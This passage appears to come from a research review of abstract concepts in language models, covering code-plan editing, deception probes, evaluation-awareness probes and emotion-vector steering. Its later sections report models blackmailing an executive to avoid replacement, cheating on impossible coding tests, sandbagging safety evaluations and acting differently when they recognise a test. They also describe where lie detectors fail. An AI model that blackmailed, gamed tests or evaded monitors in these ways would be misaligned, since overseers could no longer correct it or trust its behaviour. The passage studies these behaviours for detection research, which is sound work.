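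To separate roles from words, the researchers used pairs such as "lamp cup lamp" and "cup lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying a symbol abstraction head's output at that word from one prompt to the other moved the model towards the answer for the other rule. Since the word was the same, the copied information must have been about its role. Disabling the most important heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

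The role codes were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why content affects reasoning in language models, as it does with the flowers and roses.

A head's importance for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with its importance for function vectors. This is compatible with the finding that function vectors depend on format, because the two studies varied different things. Yang and colleagues changed the words and kept one format, while Opiełka and colleagues showed that the vectors change when the format does. The output of the same heads could be unaffected by which words fill the pattern and still depend on the prompt's format.

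### Training that produces a rule instead of a shortcut

In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on these patterns to find out when role codes form. To test for these codes, they subtracted the average activation for one role at the third word and added the average for the other. They then measured the flip rate, the share of answers that switched to the one the opposite rule would give.

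The variety of the training data made the largest difference. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten. Some networks trained on data with little variety developed role codes long after they had learned to give the right answers by another method.

Li and Webb also restricted some words to role A during training and others to role B, so that a network could succeed by learning each word's role. When every word was restricted this way, accuracy on similar test examples stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed because they relied on the learned associations, which now gave the wrong answer, while networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded. High accuracy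 on test examples similar to the training data was therefore not enough to show whether a network had learned the rule.

The design of the network mattered less. Even a simple network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. The small networks did not fully reproduce what happens in Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads, and they applied the rule by a different method.

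Large models are also sensitive to how a relation is presented. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tested whether models can combine family relations equally well in ordinary English and in invented terms, such as "wug" for siblings and "nuk" for a parent. Both versions used the same family tree, question and answer, and the prompts defined the invented terms, so the models had all the information they needed in either version. Their performance still differed reliably between the two.

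## Algorithms and coding strategies represented apart from the programming language

Code is a convenient place to look for abstract representations because programmers can write the same computation in many languages and check the results by running it, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Programmers can also choose different strategies for the same task. A program that adds up the digits of a number can loop through them (iteration) or handle one digit and then call itself on the rest (recursion).

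Models share some of their internal representations between programming languages, but the amount varies widely. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons that respond to a construct such as a loop when it is used in a program, but not when its keyword appears in a comment or a variable name. For loops, the overlap between the Python and Rust neurons was 34% in one coding model and 53% in another. For function definitions, it was 4% and 15%. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a study by Naganna and colleagues, who found neurons shared by arithmetic in symbols, words and Python, and corrected some of a model's errors by copying activations between these formats.

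These findings are about single constructs and operations. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (October 2026), Christensen, Ray and colleagues asked whether a model's plan for a whole program separates into what the program computes, the language it is written in and the strategy it follows.

### Adding and subtracting parts of a plan

Let Z be the model's internal state after it has read a programming task. Christensen and colleagues propose that

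Z ≈ Z₀ + F(function) + L(language) + S(strategy),

where Z₀ is whatever all programming tasks have in common. "Function" here means the computation, such as adding up digits. The formula makes a strong claim because each term depends on one thing only. L(Rust), for example, has to be the same whether the program adds digits or multiplies them.

One consequence is that researchers can build an edit for Rust without using Rust. Suppose they want to turn the state for "add the digits, in Rust" into the state for "multiply the digits, in Rust". They give the model both tasks in Java and subtract:

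Z(multiply, Java) − Z(add, Java) ≈ F(multiply) − F(add).

The subtraction cancels the Java term, Z₀ and the strategy term. The researchers repeat it in other languages, leaving out Rust, and average the results.

This invented example represents a state with one number, although a real state consists of many. Ignoring strategy, let Z₀ be 2, F(add) be 1, F(multiply) be 4 and L(Rust) be −1. If the measured difference between the two tasks is 2.8 in Java and 3.2 in Haskell, the average edit is 3. The Rust state for adding is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The edit raises it to 5, which is the Rust state for multiplying, 2 + 4 − 1. If the model had a separate code for multiplication in each language, an edit computed from Java and Haskell would be useless in Rust.

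### Hiding the task from the model

A model can normally attend to the task description while it writes a program, so an edit to its internal state may compete with the original instructions. For each token it reads, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which its attention heads use when they process later tokens. Christensen and colleagues ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction and padded the prompts so that this instruction always occupied the same positions. After the model had read the whole prompt, they masked the task description so that the attention heads could no longer access it. The vectors stored for the formatting instruction, which are the Z in the formula, then held whatever task information the model could still use.

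Many models could not write a correct program with the description masked, but the most capable coding models still performed well. The screening covered 26 instruction-tuned models on 31 tasks in 10 programming languages. A program counted as correct only if it gave the right output for all six test inputs. Three of the tasks had invented rules, so that models could not solve the whole set from memory.

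Those models also tend to have some layers that see only nearby text or keep a running summary, so they already have to carry information forward. Versions without instruction training did much worse under masking, though they also needed a different style of prompt. The ending can hold only a limited amount. Given more instructions, Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, needed a longer ending to hold them all, and it was more likely to depend on rereading the instructions that mattered little to the computation.

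### Replacing, supplying and combining parts

The researchers used the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries one running state forward and cannot look back at earlier tokens. The control was Pythia-6.9B, which has had little training on code. The main experiments used four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. The edited prompts covered nine languages but not Python, because the models write it by default and including it would have inflated the scores.

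They ran three tests:

- In transport, the prompt specifies a function and a language, and the edit replaces one of them. A Rust program that would have added digits should now multiply them.
- In installation, the prompt leaves one of them out, and the edit supplies it.
- In composition, the prompt specifies neither. The researchers add a function edit and a language edit that they estimated separately. To get digit multiplication in Haskell, they use a function edit from prompts that never ask for Haskell and a language edit from prompts that never ask for multiplication.

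Edits built entirely from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits built from the recipient's own language. Combining a function with a language also worked well. Strategy edits switched programs between recursion and iteration, but they worked better when the researchers estimated them in the same context. The same procedure had no comparable effect in Pythia, so it does not work on every language model.

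Combining function, language and strategy in one edit was much harder. Some drop is likely even if the formula is right, because errors accumulate. If three independent edits each worked 80% of the time, all three would work together only 51% of the time. But the formula also assumes that a strategy has the same code in every language, and this assumption was its weakest part.

In a further experiment, the researchers estimated edits for modifying a computation, such as doubling or squaring its result, and applied them to a different computation, in a different language and with different wording. For example, an edit for squaring might be estimated from prompts about sums and products, then applied to a prompt about the largest digit. Out of 160 attempts each, the edited RWKV-7 wrote a correct program in 111, Qwen in 88, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma in 71 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma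 in 48. Random edits, edits for the wrong modification and unedited prompts never produced the target program. Of RWKV-7's 49 wrong programs, 48 contained a visible but incorrect attempt at the modification.

These success rates are lower than they would be if the parts simply added together. In Gemma-4-31B, a squaring edit taken only from digit sums also worked for products and maximums, but only within a limited range of strengths. When the researchers moved the model's state gradually from one function to another, the program switched abruptly from the old function to the new one, and the model wrote fewer valid programs near the switching point. The additive formula therefore seems to describe small regions of the model's internal space better than the whole of it.

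Measurements of unedited activations fit the idea of a shared stage in the middle of the network. When the models solved 20 tasks in every programming language, the task explained more of the variation in middle-layer activations than the language did. Language mattered more in the earlier and later layers, much as it does with English, French and Chinese. In Pythia, however, the programming language explained more of the variation than the task in every layer.

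### Moving what a model learned from one program

The edits described so far came from instructions in English. Christensen and colleagues also tested whether a model can read a program in one programming language and reuse what it extracted in another. They showed the model a single program, followed by a shared ending with an instruction to write the same function. They copied the model's state at that ending into a prompt that contained no example and only then named the target language, so the model had formed the state before the target language was given.

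The researchers used four functions with made-up names. "Thulep" is the largest digit minus the smallest, and "vantril" is the number of different digits. "Kanex" adds one to each digit before summing them, and "faromin" does the same but counts each different digit once. Ten languages give 90 ordered pairs of source and target languages, or 360 across the four functions. The researchers attempted the transfer only where the model could write the function in the target language with the example masked. For RWKV-7, they checked this with the example unmasked.

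| Model | Pairs that qualified, out of 360 | Correct program after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 |
| RWKV-7 | 307 | 307 |

Prompts without the transferred state never produced the function. Moving a usable state to a new prompt rarely damaged it, but forming one was less reliable, since Qwen failed to qualify in about half of the pairs.

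Averaging the states from several source languages can lose part of a function. The averaged state worked in 76 of 80 cases for thulep and vantril, but for kanex in Gemma-4-31B it produced an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. States from individual kanex programs had worked in 42 of 50 cases. Averaging kept the familiar computation but lost the unusual step of adding one. When an abstraction drops such a step, the resulting program runs without errors but gives the wrong answer.

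The state could be just a compressed copy of the example. To check, the researchers used the same language for source and target, so that a model with a copy could reproduce the example exactly. The table shows how many of 40 programs were identical to the example and how many were correct.

| Model | Example visible | Example masked | State moved to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 identical, 40 correct | 0 identical, 31 correct | 0 identical, 32 correct |
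| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 35 identical, 40 correct | 1 identical, 30 correct | 1 identical, 30 correct |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 identical, 40 correct | 0 identical, 18 correct | 0 identical, 18 correct |
| RWKV-7 | 35 identical, 40 correct | not tested | 35 identical, 40 correct |

When the Gemma and Qwen models could see the example, they nearly always copied it. When they had only the state, they wrote a different program that often computed the same thing, so the state preserved the computation better than it preserved the text. Fewer of these programs were correct, which shows that the state also lost information. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the example word for word from its state in 35 of 40 cases. Its perfect record in the transfer test is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction, because it could have kept the whole program and translated it afterwards.

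In the last transfer test, the researchers updated each model's weights by training it on nine Python examples of one of the four functions, then asked for the function in the nine other languages. The capable models wrote each function correctly in more than one of these languages. Pythia learned the function in Python but could not write it in any other language, including languages it otherwise knew.

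Learning from nine examples in one language is efficient, but the functions are new mainly in name. Counting the different digits in a number is a common exercise that a strong coding model can surely do in Rust already. The training may have done little more than attach the word "vantril" to a computation the model could already write in ten languages. This transfer is useful for requests that are new only on the surface, but it does not show that a model can learn an algorithm with a new structure in Python and then write it in Haskell.

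### Why a network might store a computation once

Christensen and colleagues explain shared codes as a way to save space. Their argument builds on Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, who trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each token combined the outputs of all five without marking the parts. Because each process has a three-dimensional state, tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The trained networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

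If the processes are independent once the tokens are known, networks can track them separately without losing anything. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other, tracking them separately gave worse predictions, but the networks still learned to do this first and added the missing dimensions only gradually.

Real training data comes from many sources, but each document usually comes from only one. Ray, Riechers and Shai show in *the geometry of nonergodic composition* that a good predictor of such data has to infer both which source it is reading and what state that source is in. They found both kinds of information in the activations of a small transformer trained on two sources.

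Programs in different languages are like sources that have some of their machinery in common. Suppose there are K sources, the common part takes m dimensions and the part peculiar to each source takes n. Then

separate copies: K × (m + n) dimensions
one shared copy: m + K × n dimensions

and sharing saves (K − 1) × m. In an example by Christensen and colleagues, there are 20 sources, the common part takes 10 dimensions and each source's own part takes 5. Separate copies need 300 dimensions and a shared copy needs 110, with no loss in prediction.

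To test whether ordinary next-token training produces the shared version, the researchers created a toy programming setting with three "functions" and eight "languages". A function is a pattern in a string of symbols. In one function, every third symbol is usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. A language determines which tokens stand for the symbols. In each language, a symbol appears as a token shared by all eight languages 80% of the time and as a token unique to that language the other 20%.

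They trained two kinds of transformer on this data, one that could look back only seven tokens and one that could look back over the whole sequence. Both predicted almost as well as the best possible method, but in the composition test the short-view network succeeded 99% of the time and the full-view network 9%. The full-view network did no better, scoring 8%, when the researchers gave it the correct prompt and then masked that prompt. It had stored almost nothing about the task at the place they were editing.

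The likely reason is that a network with a full view can look back at the task whenever it needs to, while a network with a short view has to pass the information along before it goes out of view. Two networks can therefore predict equally well but store completely different information at a given place. A network without a shared code at that place might still have one elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that their miniature world does not prove that large language models develop shared codes for the same reason.

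### Haskell-flavoured Java

The main results come from models chosen because they store the task in an accessible place. Most of the same edits failed on Mistral-Small-3.2. When the description was visible, the model mostly followed it instead of the edit. Masking the description made the edits work more often, but the model's programs became much worse. These experiments cannot determine whether Mistral's model represents functions and languages separately somewhere else.

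The source and recipient prompts also described each function in exactly the same words, so an edit might have transferred information about the wording. When the researchers used paraphrases, the edits still largely worked, though less often. All four functions in the main experiments process the digits of one number, a tiny part of programming. Tasks such as searching a graph or managing a database may not divide as neatly into parts.

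Strategy is where the separation is least clean. The researchers asked Gemma-4-31B for a Java program and added a strategy edit for iteration taken from Haskell. Java programmers would normally write a loop, and the model did so when it was asked for iteration in words. Haskell has no ordinary loops, and its programmers get the same effect by other means, such as combining the items of a list step by step. The edited model wrote valid Java in this Haskell-like style. In another example, a state from an iterative Haskell program led to a Java method that calls itself, which is recursion. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the strategy term needs a correction that depends on the language:

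S(strategy) + a correction for this strategy in this language.

The correction makes sense because a language's tools affect which way of writing a program is natural. It also means that a learned preference for iteration will carry over more faithfully from Rust to Java than from Haskell to Java.

In these experiments, "strategy" refers narrowly to the choice between recursion and iteration, two ways to write a program that produces the same output. The prompts that supplied the edits named the strategy, and the model only had to follow it. Splitting an army or a ray so that the parts converge on a target is a different kind of strategy, because the solver has to discover that it fits the problem, and choosing another one leads to failure. None of the experiments requires a model to recognise, from the structure of an unfamiliar problem, that recursion will work and iteration will not.

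The choice between recursion and iteration can depend on things unrelated to the problem. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) measured how pictures of shapes shift Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 between recursive and iterative solutions, using two to four coding problems per model in each direction. The ranking of the shapes by influence was not the same in all three models.

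## Deception, threat and testing as concepts that carry across scenes

A language model that deals with people often has to respond to something that nobody states outright. A seller may be lying, a colleague may be under threat, or the exchange may be a test set up by a researcher. These features can take almost any surface form. A false statement about a share purchase and a false statement about a whale have almost no words in common, so a single representation of both would have to be very abstract.

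Evidence about such representations can support three claims of increasing strength: researchers can read the concept from a model's activations, the concept influences what the model does, and it leads the model to respond suitably in an unfamiliar scene. Most of the evidence comes from probes and steering. Training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can also make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is one sign of shared traits.

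### How a deception probe works

A linear probe computes a score from the activations h,

score = w·h + b,

and labels a response deceptive if the score is above a threshold. Researchers supply responses labelled honest or deceptive, and an algorithm adjusts the vector w and the number b until the scores separate the two groups. To test for transfer, they keep w, b and the threshold fixed and apply the probe to a different kind of scene.

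In an invented example, a probe trained on trivia answers scores four lies at 3, 4, 5 and 6 and four honest answers at −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies all eight correctly. In sales conversations, the probe scores four lies at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and four honest answers at −1, 0, 0 and 3. The same threshold correctly classifies two of these lies and three of the honest answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, falls from 100% to 62.5%.

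The probe still ranks most lies above most honest answers. Of the 16 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores higher in 14. That share, 0.875, is the AUROC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies. Lowering the probe's threshold to 0.5 would raise the balanced accuracy to 87.5%, but nobody could know that without labelled sales conversations.

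Several later studies build on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. To train the probe, researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, insert the same factual sentence as its reply in both cases, and have the probe classify which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens, so the activations stop at something like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on the effect of the instruction. Its AUROC was above 0.96 in scenes where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

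The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the share caught in role-playing scenes from 96% to 73.2%.

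Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured transfer in both directions between the two kinds of deception. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario and a true fact, and a user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to lie or be honest, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
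| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 100% |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 93.4% |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 89.3% |

The probes transferred well when they only had to distinguish honesty from deception. When they also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, the probe trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 for chance, so they share a component but differ substantially.

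### Many kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original recipe on ten datasets using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 in a game where the model is instructed to lie, and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows.

They then rewrote the training instructions to target 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, concealment and partial truths. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So in almost every scene, some cue in the activations separates lies from honest answers, but that cue may be specific to the scene, and the researchers did not find one direction that works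 in all of them.

*Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), is a larger test with 72,863 responses from four open models. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the belief the lie concerns, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when moved from one type to another. In its hardest dataset, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, though it has been shown to know it. *The Geometry of Lies*, by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), reports that the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, a more extreme version of what happened in the sales example.

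Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction computed from role-play by subtracting the average activations for honest characters from those for deceptive ones. In three of the four models, it transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on lies about knowledge, it mostly tracked the wording of the replies. Of Llama's 139 lies in the hardest dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether the text of a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

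To remove that cue, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, the role-play directions at Llama's middle layer did no better than random directions can. A direction for knowledge did better. To make it, the researchers inserted the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, then took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. It detects whether the model knows the answer, which is what makes a denial false, so it would presumably be little help in detecting a bluff.

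Cooney and colleagues found another limit, which is that probes detected lies less accurately in models they had fine-tuned to lie than in models prompted to lie. One fine-tuned model translates into French as if the user were a woman, and its written reasoning states that she is, but it denies knowing her gender when asked. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models and 0.52 on the fine-tuned ones (chance is 0.50). Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounted for part of the drop in accuracy. The balanced accuracy of a probe that reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

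The Goldowsky-Dill probe was also near chance when a prompt alone made the model keep the gender secret, so it failed on this style of lie even without fine-tuning. The models were not simply too weak to represent lying clearly, either. Across 31 open models told to lie, detection improved with the models' general capability.

### Wording, topic and role-play

A probe that works in several scenes may be detecting something that merely accompanies deception in all of them. The standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

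von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of explanation on eight earlier probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated the true and false answers well. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt.

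They also built a test of whether the probe tracks truth rather than obedience to instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and includes a probe by Cundy and Gleave (2025).

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
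|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe was trained on cases in which obeying the prompt meant giving a false answer, so obedience no longer indicated truth. It was bound to do well on the obedience test, so its result with the character prompts is more informative. Obedience cannot fully explain the other probes' failures, because Cundy and Gleave's probe did worst on the obedience test and still handled the character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more misleading cues remain to be found.

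Their standard is also debatable. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. Many people would call that acting rather than lying. A probe that accepts the character's false answers has not necessarily failed to detect deception.

### Reading a lie and causing one

Luikham also steered Llama with the deception directions to see whether they influence its replies, and had another model rate the replies for deception from 0 to 100. On prompts that gave Llama only an incentive to deceive, the average fabrication score was 6.2. Adding the fabrication direction from instructed deception raised it to 84.8. Subtracting the corresponding omission direction lowered omission from 49.7 to 17.4. Directions from spontaneous deception also affected instructed prompts, though less reliably. Adding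 one to prompts that asked for honesty raised fabrication only to 22.4, but omission reached 80.9.

Subtracting the direction for instructed deception turned about 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, while pushing in random directions did the same for 35%. This is causal evidence that the two kinds of deception have something in common inside the model, although part of the effect is not specific to that direction. The percentages are uncertain because there were few spontaneous fabrications.

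Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, but steering directions taken from those tokens worked poorly. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 53%.

### Recognising a test

If a model has a general concept of being tested, it could behave well in an unfamiliar evaluation and differently in ordinary use. Researchers look for this concept, usually called evaluation awareness, by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts that suggest real use from those on prompts that suggest a test. They then check whether the resulting direction also separates tests from ordinary requests in other prompts.

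*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law. The main analysis excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, over concerns that their training data had included benchmark material.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 to 0.792 between the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the benchmark, which weakens the case for leaving it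 out. The two studies otherwise used different generations of models, so a rise in one family and a fall in another could both be real.

The signal was strongest in late layers in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, and in earlier layers in the larger ones. In the two largest Qwen models, it peaked in the first few layers. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. But in the studies of languages and code, the abstract representations were in the middle layers, so a peak that early could also mean that the probe was detecting vocabulary.

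Models often fail to report what a probe can detect. When Manek asked Qwen 2.5 3B directly whether prompts were tests, it was right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it had the best probe result in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Probes separated real user conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test. The probe's score was hardly related to whether an answer contained such a sign. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation.

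Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Pushing activations towards the test side made the models mention being tested more often, with the largest increases ranging from about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that steering affects what models say about tests, which is a narrower result than showing that it affects how honestly or safely they act. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it treats a situation as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset, while steering vectors had less effect.

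Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version never blackmailed anyone in a scene designed to tempt it to do so. The company's researchers attribute this to the model recognising the evaluation, and they had to use an earlier version to study the behaviour.

### Emotion concepts and conduct

That blackmail scene comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which has the strongest evidence that a general concept affects how a model behaves in social scenes. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that were also prominent in neutral text. This gave them vectors for concepts such as "desperate", "afraid" and "calm". They stress that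 the vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one message, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy and only one digit had changed. The model must have combined the number with the rest of the message to represent the threat.

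To test the effect on behavior, the researchers steered the model in two scenes that have little in common with the stories. In one, an AI assistant at a company reads emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model has to write a function that adds up a list, but one of the tests requires an impossible speed. The model can admit this or cheat with code that passes the tests without solving the general problem. The steering strength was 5% of the usual size of the activations.

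| Vector | Behaviour | Suppressed | Unsteered | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Blackmail | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | Blackmail | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Desperate | Cheating on the tests | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Calm | Cheating on the tests | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering moved from strongly suppressing the "desperate" vector to strongly adding it. Unsteered runs also provide evidence, which matters because steering can produce unnatural activations. Among six versions of the blackmail scene, those that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activation before the model began its reply. The concept could also affect behavior without showing in the text, since the model's reasoning about the list function contained no visible emotion while the concept was active.

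These results show that concepts taken from stories about fictional people can change what the model does as an assistant, in scenes as different as office politics and programming. Choosing a suitable strategy requires more, because strengthening the same concept can improve conduct in one scene and worsen it in another. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but also made the model more sycophantic. Strengthening "loving" led it to tell a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters that this was a gift, whereas the unsteered model politely questioned the belief. Suppressing either vector made the model harsher.

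A small amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed the leverage that blackmail depends on. The concept made aggressive responses more likely, whether or not they served the assistant's goal.

An experiment on strategy selection would need scenes that share a concept but call for different responses. Someone planning a surprise party and someone hiding an overdose are both concealing something, but a helpful model would keep the first secret and act on the second. In the learning bound, λ is large for such a pair because no single response to the shared code is right in both scenes. Researchers could copy the code for concealment from one scene into the other and check whether the model still chose the response that suited the receiving scene. None of the studies of deception, testing or emotion made that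 comparison.

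## Solving known problems in unfamiliar programming languages

One way to test transfer is to ask a model to solve a familiar problem in a programming language that was rare in its training data. The task looks new, but the strategy the model would use in Python still works if the model can express it in that language.

Esoteric languages are useful for such tests because their inventors deliberately made them strange and hardly anyone uses them. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program is a play whose characters compute by talking to each other. Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and execution can run in four directions. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, even numbers, out of functions. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. In principle, all five can express any computation that Python can.

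### The same task in Python and Brainfuck

Suppose the input is two digits, such as 34, and the program has to print their sum. In Python, this takes two lines:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move along the row, `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the commands inside them for as long as the current cell is not 0. This program does the same job:

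```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

Brainfuck stores each character as a code, and the code for a digit is 48 more than the digit itself.

| Part of the program | What it does with the input 34 |
|---|---|
| `,>,` | Puts the codes for "3" and "4", which are 51 and 52, in the first two cells |
| `[-<+>]` | Moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, making 103 |
| `++++++[-<-------->]` | Subtracts 8 from the first cell six times, leaving 55 |
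| `<.` | Prints the character whose code is 55, which is "7" |

The program fails if the sum has two digits. A general version has to handle negative numbers and totals such as 1,000, which do not fit in one cell. It must therefore store each number as a series of digits and carry from one to the next, as in ordinary written addition, which every capable model knows.

### Results without tools

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 standard problems at four levels of difficulty and had five models attempt each one in the five languages. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests. Every prompt included documentation for the language. One of the researchers had used the same documentation to write correct solutions to most of the problems, so the documentation contained enough information to solve those problems. The researchers did not test how well other people would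 do.

GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, "xhigh", and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score across all models and five prompting methods was 11.2% in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace. Every problem solved in these languages was at the easiest level.

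Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. According to the paper's appendix, the examples were easy problems from the benchmark. If they stayed in the test, a model could have scored 3.75% by copying them, yet all five models scored zero in Whitespace. The models may have struggled as much with producing long runs of invisible characters as with understanding the language. Sharma and Chopra confirmed that the models' tokenizers can represent Whitespace programs, but the models kept adding visible text even when told not to.

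The most effective method showed the model how its program had failed and let it revise up to five times. Adding a second model to explain the failure did not improve results further.

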